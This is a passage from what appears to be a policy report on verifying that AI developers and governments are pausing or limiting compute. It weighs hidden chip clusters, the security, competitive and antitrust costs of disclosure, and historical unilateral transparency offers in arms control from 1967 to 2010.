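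A company that hides chips has to keep many outsiders quiet. Anthropic's landlords, chip suppliers and financial auditors could together confirm nearly all of its compute, if Anthropic let them share their records with one trusted auditor. A government that wanted to hide a cluster might control all these outsiders, or be able to order them to keep quiet.

| Evidence | When a company acts alone | When its government helps to hide the chips |
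|---|---|---|
| Sales and customs records | Chipmakers and customs officers can contradict the company | Foreign chipmakers still can, but domestic ones and customs may not |
| Contracts and invoices | Landlords, banks and auditors hold copies | The state can classify them |
| Electricity use | Utilities can report it | The state can withhold the records |
| Satellite images | Competitors can buy them | Foreign governments can take them without permission |
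| Whistleblowers | They can go to the authorities or the press | They may have to contact a foreign government and risk prison |

A foreign government therefore relies more on its national technical means, the satellites and other intelligence tools it can use without the other side's cooperation, but it could still miss a lot. AI Futures Project modeled a Chinese effort to divert chips that began a year before an agreement with the United States. It estimates that China could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the US getting unambiguous evidence of a violation, according to a passage a reader quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*. This 80% interval assumes that both governments act competently. With today's 20.2 million chips, it would mean between about 20,000 and 280,000, so the 60,000-chip cluster is well within the range. AI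 Futures Project says that its team disagreed about covert projects and remains very uncertain.

The Chinese government has the same problem with the United States. Even if Anthropic proved that it had declared every chip it owned or rented, Chinese officials would still not know whether an American agency had a cluster of its own, because no company can answer that question on its government's behalf.

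How much doubt a government will accept is partly a political choice. In 1963, American and Soviet negotiators disagreed about how many yearly inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests would need. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, neither side's number came from a technical expert, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. An AI agreement could likewise cover only the largest clusters, but its members would have to accept that someone might have 60,000 hidden chips.

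### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was a member of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and let the IAEA inspect its declared nuclear material. The inspectors reported no violation. After the war, the UN Security Council gave them much wider access, and they uncovered a large secret program to enrich uranium, with help from intelligence and a defector. One of the program's methods was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and then largely abandoned.

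Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors visited regularly, and some at places Iraq had never declared. These two cases correspond to the two kinds of hidden cluster that Baker and colleagues describe. Earlier inspectors had checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but they had little power to check whether it was complete. In response, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives the agency more information and access to some undeclared locations in countries that accept the protocol.

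*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) lists four clear clandestine nuclear efforts discovered since 1991, those of Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. It also cites IAEA assessments that put the probability of detection at about 90%. The four cases can't confirm that figure, because nobody knows how many programs escaped detection. The figure is also a poor guide to detecting AI chips, which have thousands of ordinary uses and don't leave radioactive traces.

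### How South Africa argued that its list was complete

South Africa joined the same treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material that October. Inspectors had to check whether the list was complete. They couldn't search the whole country, so they worked out how much highly enriched uranium South Africa could have made and compared that with the amount it had declared.

A pilot plant had produced this uranium for more than a decade. The inspectors used its old operating records to calculate how much uranium had entered the plant and how much had left as product or waste. The first calculations didn't balance. After further work with South African staff, the inspectors concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced, given the uncertainty in such old data. South Africa also let them visit places that weren't on its list.

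In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The October 1991 list had included the uranium but not its purpose. Inspectors then studied the weapons program, including its records and former sites, and found no sign that South Africa had kept anything back.

A developer could argue the same way. An auditor would add up the chips that manufacturers and cloud companies say they supplied, subtract those that had failed or been resold, and compare the result with the developer's declaration. She would then check the declaration against electricity bills and job logs. If the developer had a million chips and her error were 1%, at most about 10,000 chips would remain in doubt, far fewer than 60,000. The same error across all 20.2 million chips in the world would leave about 200,000 in doubt, which is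 one reason a company can prove its declaration is complete more easily than a country can.

South Africa had already given up its nuclear weapons and wanted inspectors to believe it, so it had reason to help them interpret the gaps in its records. A developer that expects to make a similar case later should keep its purchase orders, leases, repair records and power bills from now on, including those of its affiliates.

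## What disclosure costs in security and in competition

A developer can use purchase orders, leases and power bills to help show that it has no hidden chips, but these records also reveal what it pays for its chips, who supplies them and where they are. Much other evidence of restraint has the same drawback, and evidence detailed enough to convince a rival that the developer has paused may also help the rival take advantage of the pause.

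### Why monitoring can fail even when both sides want restraint

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states keep arming, even when an agreement to stop would save both sides money, partly because inspectors who check for cheating also see things that would help their own government in a war or an arms race. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state can make cheating visible by letting inspectors in.

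In one model of arms control, one state can arm and the other can monitor it. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to deter it. It also has to reveal so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than break it and exploit what it has learned. If satellites and spies catch enough cheating on their own, the two states can agree without inspections. Otherwise, they can agree only if some level of monitoring deters cheating without revealing too much.

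Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Suppose secret training is worth 6 points to the monitored side if nobody notices, and getting caught costs it the agreement, worth 4 points. If monitoring catches cheating with probability *p*, cheating brings an average of

6(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 6 − 10*p*,

so it stops paying when *p* reaches 60%. Now suppose that the same monitoring gives the other side secrets worth 5*p* points if it breaks the agreement to use them, while keeping the agreement is worth 4. It will keep the agreement as long as *p* is no more than 80%. Any level of monitoring between 60% and 80% therefore works. If the secrets were worth 8*p*, the upper limit would fall to 50%, and no level would work.

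Coe and Vaynman support the model with three historical cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself. Together these three arms races account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. The cases show that the problem is common, though earlier scholars thought domestic politics was a bigger obstacle.

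In the model, the two sides could always reach an agreement if monitoring revealed nothing except cheating, however tempting cheating was. This result depends on enough access making detection certain and on monitoring never raising false alarms. Both assumptions hold poorly for AI, because inspectors with full access to a laboratory could still miss research that needs only eight chips, or mistake a safety experiment for capabilities work.

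The model also implies that stricter limits need closer monitoring. A hidden nuclear weapon matters more when everyone else has none than when everyone has a hundred. Similarly, a secret training run would give a developer a bigger advantage during a complete pause than under a generous cap.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the model to AI and places data centers somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognize, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A big training cluster is as conspicuous as a silo, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies, so a monitor who checks the training could also learn about the other work.

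A developer that discloses alone is worse off than the monitored state in this model. Its rivals have promised nothing in return, so they have no agreement to lose by exploiting what they learn.

### Stolen weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why a thief would want a model's weights above all. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but someone who stole its weights would have needed only its architecture and enough chips to run it, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. These prices are out of date, but running a model still costs far less than training one. By 2024, at least one of the leading models of its day, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly.

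The report defined five levels of security. It also identified 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk, estimates that most frontier developers had roughly finished level 2 and were moving to level 3, which is meant to stop insiders and organized criminals. Only level 5 is meant to stop a government that has made the developer a priority target. The estimate is one person's guess, but Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining while it strengthened its protection against weight theft suggests that it was also dissatisfied with its security.

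Published figures, such as compute totals and loss scores, don't help a thief steal the weights. Recomputation is riskier because the checker needs a copy of the weights. If the developer's site and the checker's each had an independent 5% chance of theft in a year, the chance that the weights would be stolen would nearly double, to about 10%. An embedded evaluator adds less risk because she can usually test a model through an interface that doesn't let her copy it.

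### Stolen methods

Training methods are harder to protect than weights, because a model's weights fill terabytes while an important idea may fit into a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* and identified 44 ways to steal training methods. The experts thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit human weaknesses such as careless conversation.

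A stolen method can also be worth more than a stolen model, because the thief can use it in every model it trains afterwards. By the estimate of algorithmic progress used earlier, a year of new methods is equivalent to about tripling compute. This would be especially valuable to Chinese developers, since American export controls limit their supply of chips. But a method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The developers who could gain most from a company's methods are therefore its competitors, whom it also most needs to convince of its restraint.

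A developer that improves its security may make its restraint harder to check. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard compartmentalization, in which each employee sees only what she needs, as the central defense. Inspection requires almost the opposite. An inspector who can read every message and question any engineer may learn more about the company's methods than most of its staff know. At the two highest security levels, a company might also have to restrict researchers' travel and communication, and it could hardly exempt visiting inspectors from those rules.

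### Sabotage and customers' privacy

A data center's floor plan might be useful to a foreign military but would be of little use to a competing company. Satellite images already reveal most large sites, so publishing an address discloses little. Inspectors would learn more useful details, such as which building holds the newest chips, how the cooling works and what happens when the power fails. Daley adds that inspectors could find out which sites support national-security work and how quickly a country could mobilize its chips.

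Choussat and Khoja suggest responding to refused inspections with sabotage, including poisoning training data and attacking chips with malicious software. The inspectors they propose would learn where such attacks would do the most damage. A government that expected to face these attacks later would have good reason to refuse inspection now, much as Iraq did.

Disclosure can also expose customers' secrets, because a checker who recomputes a random sample of inference sees real conversations, which may include a patient's symptoms or a law firm's strategy. With 300 samples out of billions, the risk to any one customer is tiny, but some contracts forbid showing outsiders any customer data. The developer could limit the sample to customers who give permission, but then it could hide prohibited work in the traffic that isn't sampled.

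### What competitors could learn about schedules and capacity

A competitor that knows when a large training run will begin can estimate when the next model will go on sale. It could bring forward its own release, or offer customers long contracts before the new model arrives. If the developer also discloses how it divides its compute, the figures could show that it has little spare capacity for customers. That would be a good time for a competitor to cut prices.

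Even summary figures can reveal plans. Suppose a developer reports its compute split every two weeks. The share for capabilities R&D is 20% in three successive reports and 60% in the next. A competitor would infer that a six-week pause had ended and that a large run might have started. Daley warns that observers could combine such reports with power use, satellite images and hiring to work out much more. They could also store the data and analyze it years later with better AI. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues more generally that technology that improves arms control monitoring doesn't always make agreements easier, because it can also improve espionage.

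### Antitrust limits on what competitors can tell each other

American antitrust law adds a legal risk, because the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal in themselves, including bare agreements to restrict output, and judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A court could see a joint promise to build better models more slowly as a restriction of output. If it treated the promise as illegal in itself, safety reasons probably wouldn't save it.

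A developer can slow down, publish figures and admit evaluators without making an agreement with a competitor, so these steps carry much less antitrust risk than private exchanges of figures between competitors. American regulators said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, but they distinguished this from information about prices, output, costs and strategic plans, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A training schedule or a capacity figure is much closer to a strategic plan than to a warning about an attack.

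Developers who share information through a go-between may still face antitrust risk. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes two American appeals court rulings on pricing software, in which the key question was whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. EU regulators may not need to prove a formal agreement, because an exchange of information can be enough. These cases concern prices, but a shared auditor who passed each developer's confidential figures to the others might face similar questions.

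Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks current law leaves room for cooperation on safety and has offered to meet any developer with concerns. OpenAI also says it needs no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. But those talks don't appear to be about a joint slowdown. An exemption proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would cover information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and data theft by Chinese companies,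 but apparently not training schedules.

Lawyers also disagree about how courts would view a slowdown. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director at the antitrust division, who argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and so help competition. The same article reports that carmakers paid about $1 billion in European fines for agreeing not to exceed legal requirements for reducing emissions. The precedent is imperfect because that agreement made products worse for the public, but it shows that joint technical work can turn into an illegal agreement. A new lawsuit already accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

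Antitrust law creates a problem for the kind of promise that Fudenberg and Koh's model favors. A developer that promises to stay slow only if its competitors do gives them a reason to follow, but the promise may also look like an invitation to restrict output together. A developer would be wise to consult the Justice Department before making one. Antitrust law is much less of an obstacle to convincing a foreign government, which isn't a competitor in the market.

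### Do laboratories already leak too much for inspection to matter?

On trade secrets, Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal most of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give this some support, finding that methods can leak through many channels. Coe and Vaynman's model also implies that inspection does less harm when outsiders already know a lot. Their example is a country with a free press where civilian companies own the relevant sites, which fits American AI better than Chinese AI.

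But the reply ignores how long leaks take. Suppose a Chinese developer normally learns an American company's new methods after six months, and inspection would reveal them at once. If methods halve the compute needed every eight months, six months of progress is worth

2^(6 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.7

times as much compute. Inspection would then be as useful to the Chinese developer as having about 70% more chips. If leaks took only one month, the gain would be about 9%, and the reply would be fairly convincing. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies is likely to know which figure is closer.

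Leaks are also incomplete. A thief may learn that a method exists without learning the dozens of settings that make it work, whereas an inspector could read those settings in the code. The reply also applies better to methods than to weights, which are harder to steal because they are large and sit on a limited number of servers. It is strongest for information that outsiders can already get, such as the location of a large data center.

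Finally, developers can improve their security. If Anthropic's extra protection works, less will leak, and leakage will be a weaker excuse for inspection. The reply therefore justifies some disclosure today, but it is a poor basis for an arrangement meant to last for years.

### Ways to reveal less

In the numerical example, an agreement became possible when the value of the leaked secrets fell from 8*p* to 5*p*, where *p* is the chance of catching a cheat. A developer can try to reduce that value by revealing less about everything except its restraint, but this may also lower *p*.

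**Aggregates.** The developer could publish its compute split every quarter instead of every two weeks. Suppose it spends 60% of its compute on capabilities R&D for seven weeks and 20% for six weeks. The quarterly figure is

(7 × 60 + 6 × 20) ÷ 13 ≈ 42%.

A competitor can no longer see when the pause ended, but it also can't distinguish a deep six-week cut from a steady 42%, so the report is weak evidence that the pause happened. Combining the figures for several sites hides which site matters most to a saboteur, but makes it harder for a rival to compare the figures with a particular site's power use.

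A schedule published six months late would be of little use to a competitor, because most of Anthropic's recent revenue came from models less than six months old. Some training methods stay valuable for years, so a short delay wouldn't protect them. Delay also gives a cheat more time, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, cheating can be worthwhile when detection is slow. Daley notes that discovering a prohibited run gives no warning if someone has already trained and copied the model. Hash commitments can prove that a late disclosure hasn't changed since an earlier date, but they don't help a rival that must decide today whether to slow down.

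An auditor could give only a yes-or-no answer on whether capabilities R&D took less than 20% of compute. A rival would learn very little about the developer's plans, but it couldn't tell 19% from 2%, or see that the share was rising toward the limit. Both sides should fix the question in advance. If the rival could choose a new threshold each time, it could find the share to within one percentage point with seven answers, since seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 possibilities.

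Daley would go further and let the inspected side check what the monitoring system collected, kept and passed on. He calls this *filterability*. Researchers have measured and reduced information leakage in six limited tasks, but Daley considers filterability unproven against a hostile government.

An intermediary, such as the evaluator METR, can confirm a pause without showing rivals the developer's schedule, but the rivals then have to trust the intermediary. In the earlier example, the rival's belief that the developer was showing restraint fell from 79% to 63% when there was a one-in-four chance that the intermediary would go along with a deception. An intermediary that works for several developers is also an attractive target for thieves, since one theft could expose all of those developers.

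Governments can use hardware as an intermediary, but each side will worry about who designed it. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Two rival blocs could design the hardware together and justify every choice to each other. Each could instead build the sealed enclosures for the other's chips, since it would then try to make enclosures the other couldn't open. They wouldn't want to build each other's rule-enforcing processors, because one bloc could hide a flaw that let it switch off the other's chips. Joint design would take time, so it couldn't help with a pause that starts next month.

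A developer can combine these remedies. For example, METR could confirm every two weeks that a pause was still in force, and the developer could publish the supporting figures six months later. Competitors would learn promptly whether the pause was holding and could check the figures later, while the most sensitive details stayed private for those six months.

### The measures compared

The ratings below depend on what outsiders could do with the disclosed information. "Low" means they would gain little. "Medium" means a competitor could adjust its plans or an attacker could choose a better target. "High" means someone could copy a model or the methods behind it.

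| Measure | What the rival learns | What a thief or competitor learns | Main cost | Can one developer act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitments | That records haven't changed since a given date | Almost nothing until the developer reveals the records | Low: the hashes don't reveal the files | Yes |
| Total training compute | Whether declared models stayed below a size limit | How much compute a competing model might need | Medium: competitors can plan their own runs better | Yes |
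| Audited compute split | Roughly how much compute goes to capabilities R&D | Spare capacity and the likely timing of large runs | Medium: competitors can adjust prices and releases | Yes, with a willing auditor |
| Pretraining loss | How good the declared base models are | How far ahead or behind it is | Medium: as OpenAI admits, competitors see its position more clearly | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluator's judgment of a pause | Little from the report, but more accounts to attack | Medium: evaluators see plans but don't need copies of the weights | Yes, with a willing evaluator |
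| Recomputing a sample | Whether the sampled work matches the records | Possibly the weights and customers' messages, if it breaks into the checker's facility | High: the checker needs a copy of the weights | No: it needs a checker with a secure facility |
| Network taps and limiters | Whether traffic matches the records, or that large training runs would be very slow | The timing and volume of traffic | Medium: traffic patterns can reveal activity, and limiters slow the developer's own work | Only if it owns the data center, and a foreign rival would want to inspect the equipment |
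| Reports to governments | Only what officials publish or share | Little, unless the reports leak | Low if the reports stay confidential, medium if officials publish the plans | Yes |
| Data center visits | The number and type of chips at one site | The site's layout and weak points | Medium: the details could help a saboteur | Only if it owns the site, and foreign visitors need government approval |
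| Whole-Lab Inspection | Nearly everything the company is doing | Potentially its code, methods and plans | High: inspectors could pass on the company's methods | No, if the inspectors come from a foreign government |
| Full account of chips | How much room is left for a hidden cluster | Prices, suppliers and locations | Medium: competitors can use the prices, and attackers the locations | Partly: suppliers and landlords must confirm the records |

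## Unilateral transparency offers in arms control and how rivals received them

Governments have often opened plants and weapons stores to outsiders, or released secret figures, without a treaty requiring it. Seven such offers, made between 1967 and 2010, give some idea of how rivals might respond to an AI developer that makes a similar one.

### American reactors, 1967

In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty would let the IAEA inspect civil nuclear plants in countries without nuclear weapons, but not in countries that had them. Industrial countries such as West Germany objected. According to von Baeckmann's *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States*, they feared that inspections would cost them money and expose their trade secrets, while their American competitors escaped both.

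On 2 December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson announced that the IAEA could inspect all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. The offer covered more than 80 reactors and left out six, all at military sites, according to The Press' *Nuclear Treaty Appeals* (1967). Britain made a similar offer two days later.

Johnson's offer showed that American industry would accept the same burden as its competitors, which was what the objectors wanted. In September, Canada had said it would reconsider its objections if Washington and London publicly made such a promise, according to a declassified State Department history. Johnson gave up little, since the weapons plants stayed closed to inspectors. He also wasn't trying to prove restraint, because everyone knew the United States had nuclear weapons.

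West Germany's foreign minister, Willy Brandt, called the speech "a significant step", and Italy's president welcomed it immediately. But four days after the speech, West Germany's ambassador to NATO was still asking for further assurances, and his Italian colleague had reservations about every draft of the inspection article. The year's talks ended without an agreed text. When the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, West Germany was still undecided and Italy wasn't ready to sign, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008).

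The offer seems to have helped in the longer run. A later American government analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, describes it as critical to winning over Germany and Japan. Von Baeckmann, who advised the IAEA, also thinks it contributed significantly. The American government and von Baeckmann both had an interest in giving the offer credit, but von Baeckmann can point to West Germany's own declaration when it signed the treaty.

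The inspections came late and were few. The American agreement with the IAEA took effect only in December 1980, and it let the United States withdraw material from inspection by giving notice. In 1986 inspectors visited one American fuel plant and two power reactors, and the IAEA devoted only about 11% of its inspection effort to countries with nuclear weapons. Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013) explains that inspections cost money, and that the IAEA learned little or nothing useful from checking one more civil plant in a country that already had the bomb. The promise of equal treatment therefore probably mattered more than the inspections.

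The Soviet Union, which had refused in 1967 to admit foreign inspectors, accepted inspections at some civil plants in 1985. That was much too late for Johnson's offer to be a likely cause.

### Seismic stations near Semipalatinsk, 1986

The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1985 and invited the United States to stop too, but the United States kept testing. One issue was whether outsiders could detect a secret test, and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, set out to show that they could. On 28 May 1986, it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes the project's purpose as showing that verification was no obstacle to a moratorium or a ban.

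Underground nuclear explosions shake the ground, and nearby instruments can detect smaller explosions than distant instruments can. American researchers set up the first seismic station on 9 July, six weeks after the agreement, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. The Soviet leadership formally endorsed the project the same day, according to a document at the National Security Archive. One station was less than 100 miles from the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan.

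This was the best check in any of the seven cases. Thomas Cochran of NRDC, who had negotiated the agreement, was confident that the instruments would detect an unannounced test. But the Soviet government had not decided whether the Americans could keep monitoring if it resumed testing. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Cochran suspected the Soviets didn't want the Americans to measure their explosions precisely. Instruments that could confirm a pause in testing could also reveal the size of the weapons once the pause ended, which is the kind of problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

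The stations also couldn't show how much the Soviet Union was giving up. If its scientists had just finished their most important tests, the pause would have set them back much less than it appeared to. Rivals could have the same doubt about an AI developer that postpones a training run.

The United States never joined the moratorium, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987. The two governments did agree in principle in 1986 to discuss how to verify a test ban. The Los Angeles Times' *It's Encouraging* notes that Moscow had approved the American expedition shortly before, but the timing doesn't show that the stations led to the agreement.

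An interviewer in Columbia University's *Thomas B. Cochran Oral History* (2026) describes Cochran's early work with the Soviets as an important basis for a later deal that turned 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel. The remark comes from a generous introduction of a guest, so it is weak evidence that the work helped bring about the deal.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1987

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty required each side to put new early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outward, so that they couldn't easily support a nationwide missile defense. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, and said it was for tracking objects in space. An internal Soviet note from December 1986, published by the National Security Archive, admits that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inland.

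In early September 1987 the Soviets let three Democratic congressmen, Bob Carr, Thomas Downey and Jim Moody, tour the radar site. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Give 3 U.S. Lawmakers a Tour of Controversial Radar Site* reported that they were believed to be the first official American visitors. The congressmen's photographs showed missing electrical connectors and roughly cut cables, which supported the Soviet claim that the radar wasn't working.

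The delegation went further and said that a radar that wasn't working was not "deployed" and so didn't violate the treaty. *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk*, a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, cited this as an example of how people could misrepresent the evidence. The tour let the delegation see whether the radar was working, but the main dispute was about its location and direction, which Washington already knew.

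The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the State Department called the visit "a small but welcome step" but said such tours were no substitute for effective verification. Downey claimed the visit had set a precedent nobody could undo. Less than two weeks later the Senate again demanded that the Soviets dismantle the radar, according to a presidential report at the Reagan Library (1987).

Downey was partly right about the precedent. In December the Soviets let an American government team examine and photograph equipment from two other disputed radars. They had also stopped work at Krasnoyarsk, and later offered to dismantle the radar for American concessions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Fisher (1989) notes in *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* that Moscow had admitted the violation by November 1989. The tour looks like an early step in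 the Soviet retreat, but Congress had been pressing for dismantlement since well before the tour.

### Chemical weapons at Shikhany, 1987

Until April 1987 the Soviet Union denied having any chemical weapons. That October it invited diplomats and military experts from 45 countries to Shikhany, its largest chemical warfare site, to encourage talks on a worldwide ban. The visitors saw 19 specimens of chemical weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Put Chemical Arms on Display*. They also watched a demonstration of how to destroy a lethal agent.

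The Soviet chemical weapons exhibition may have been accurate, but visitors could confirm only that the weapons on display existed, not how many the Soviet Union had or whether it had others. Some Western military visitors doubted the claim that they had seen every type, according to NZPA-AFP's *Display of Soviet chemical weapons*.

Western diplomats at the site welcomed the visit as a "first step". A British minister told Parliament it was "a welcome, albeit limited, step" and pointed out how recently the Soviets had admitted to having chemical weapons (Hansard, *Chemical weapons*). The United States kept to its plan, already approved by Congress, to start making new chemical weapons on 1 December. After the tour, the commander of the Soviet chemical forces complained that the new production might "torpedo" the talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets See New U.S. Chemical Arms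 as Threat*.

Burck reports in *Recent Progress Toward Chemical Disarmament* that some American officials had championed strict inspections in full confidence that Moscow would refuse. When Moscow adopted those proposals, an intense debate began in the American military and intelligence agencies, which would have to accept the same inspections. A government may ask for transparency before deciding whether it wants to reciprocate.

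The British responded more readily. In 1988 they showed a Soviet team their own chemical defense establishment and planned a return visit to Shikhany, according to Chemistry in Britain's *Russian and British teams discuss chemical warfare* (1988). The Shikhany display was one of many steps toward the Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1993. Nobody can say how much the display sped up the negotiations.

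### Visits between Argentina and Brazil, from 1987

Argentina and Brazil were longtime rivals, and each had developed ways to enrich uranium, a process that can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, wanted the two countries to inspect each other's plants. Brazil had avoided such an agreement since at least 1985.

In July 1987 President Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina showed President José Sarney of Brazil the secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. The plant surprised the Brazilian technicians, who discovered that Argentina was ten years ahead of them, Sarney later said, according to Defesa Aérea & Naval's *Argentina estava dez anos à frente na questão nuclear, diz ex-presidente*.

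This could easily have backfired, since a country that learns it is ten years behind has a reason to speed up. Instead, Sarney sent a special envoy to Buenos Aires with a letter in September. Alfonsín received the envoy as soon as he arrived, according to the Wilson Center's *Cable on Ambassador Rubens Ricupero's Meetings with President Alfonsín* (1987). In April 1988 Alfonsín visited Brazil's own enrichment plant at Aramar, and the two presidents set up a permanent committee on nuclear matters, to meet every 120 days. In November a joint visit to Ezeiza covered Argentina's work on reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.

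These visits showed roughly how advanced each program was, but a president's tour couldn't show how much uranium a plant had enriched or whether another plant existed. Pereira (2017) describes Brazil's parallel nuclear program as a liability in the relationship during this period, and credits the permanent institutions of 1988–91 with ending the remaining mistrust. In 1991 the two countries created a joint agency, ABACC, whose inspectors check the nuclear material in both.

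Alfonsín's offer got the best response in this group, but he made it under unusually favorable conditions. *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980* shows that the two countries' military governments held a summit on nuclear cooperation in 1980. A joint working group followed in 1985. By 1987 both countries had civilian presidents who wanted better relations. The Christian Science Monitor's *Brazilian-Argentine summit yields nuclear power pact* reports that both presidents said their countries would gain more as friends than as enemies.

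### Soviet biological laboratories, 1991

The Soviet Union was much less willing to open its biological laboratories. It had signed the 1972 convention that banned biological weapons, but then built a huge secret program, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain and described the program. The British and American ambassadors formally protested in Moscow the following May.

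*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) traces the Soviet response through internal documents. In January 1990, when the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans, the defense minister objected that this would contradict earlier Soviet denials. In August, the foreign minister's talking points for a meeting with his American counterpart still included a denial that the country had biological weapons. British and American experts visited some of the laboratories in January 1991, but only after long negotiations.

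The visiting experts left even more suspicious than before. The program was real, so their suspicion was justified and doesn't mean the visits failed. They could also compare the official explanations with what Pasechnik had said. But even a reassuring tour would have proved little. *Biohazard*, a memoir by Biopreparat's former first deputy chief, Alibek, describes a network of more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan.

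In September 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia admitted that it had violated the convention until that March and agreed to open its laboratories to American inspectors if Russians could visit American ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Admits It Violated Pact on Biological Warfare* (1992). The Spectator (1993) reported evidence that Russia was still hiding part of its program.

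The inspections soon stopped. A British minister told Parliament in 1994 that experts had visited five sites since the agreement (Hansard, 1994). In 1999 another minister put the number at four and gave partly different dates (Hansard, 1999). Both said the latest visit was in January 1994, so there had apparently been none in the following five years.

### America's warhead total, 2010

On 3 May 2010 the United States announced that its stockpile had held 5,113 nuclear warheads the previous September, 84% fewer than at its peak in 1967. *Officials declassify nuclear stockpile details to promote transparency* (Miles, 2010) reports that officials hoped the disclosure would help limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The total left out several thousand retired warheads waiting to be dismantled.

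Outsiders couldn't count the warheads, but they could compare the disclosed total with independent estimates. Kristensen points out in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* that it differed by only 87 warheads from the estimate he and his colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists had published the year before. The close match made the official figure easier to believe, but it also meant that rivals learned little from it.

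Britain responded 23 days later. Its foreign secretary, William Hague, told Parliament that the country's stockpile would not exceed 225 warheads, of which up to 160 were available for use. Britain had never before revealed a maximum for its whole stockpile. Hague said that more openness would build trust between countries with and without nuclear weapons, CBS News reported.

Russia praised the American disclosure but did not publish its own total. A spokesman said Russia could consider revealing its number of deployed strategic warheads once the New START treaty took effect, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reveals Nuclear Force Plan, Arsenal Levels*. Deployed strategic warheads are only part of a country's stockpile.

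China didn't publish a total either, although an American official had used the announcement to complain of "little visibility" into China's program (The Express Tribune, *US says nuclear arsenal includes 5,113 warheads*). When the United States later criticized China's secrecy again, China answered that its strategy and intentions were more transparent, citing its promise never to use nuclear weapons first (Hiroshima for Peace, *Transparency in Nuclear Forces, Fissile Material for Nuclear Weapons, and Nuclear Strategy/Doctrine*). China had far fewer warheads than the United States, and a country with a small arsenal may stay silent to hide its vulnerability.

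The American disclosures also lapsed later, when the first Trump administration withheld the figures for some years. The Biden administration published them in October 2021.

### The offers compared

| Offer | Was it costly? | Could outsiders check it? | Did the other side already want an agreement? | Did its domestic politics allow an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
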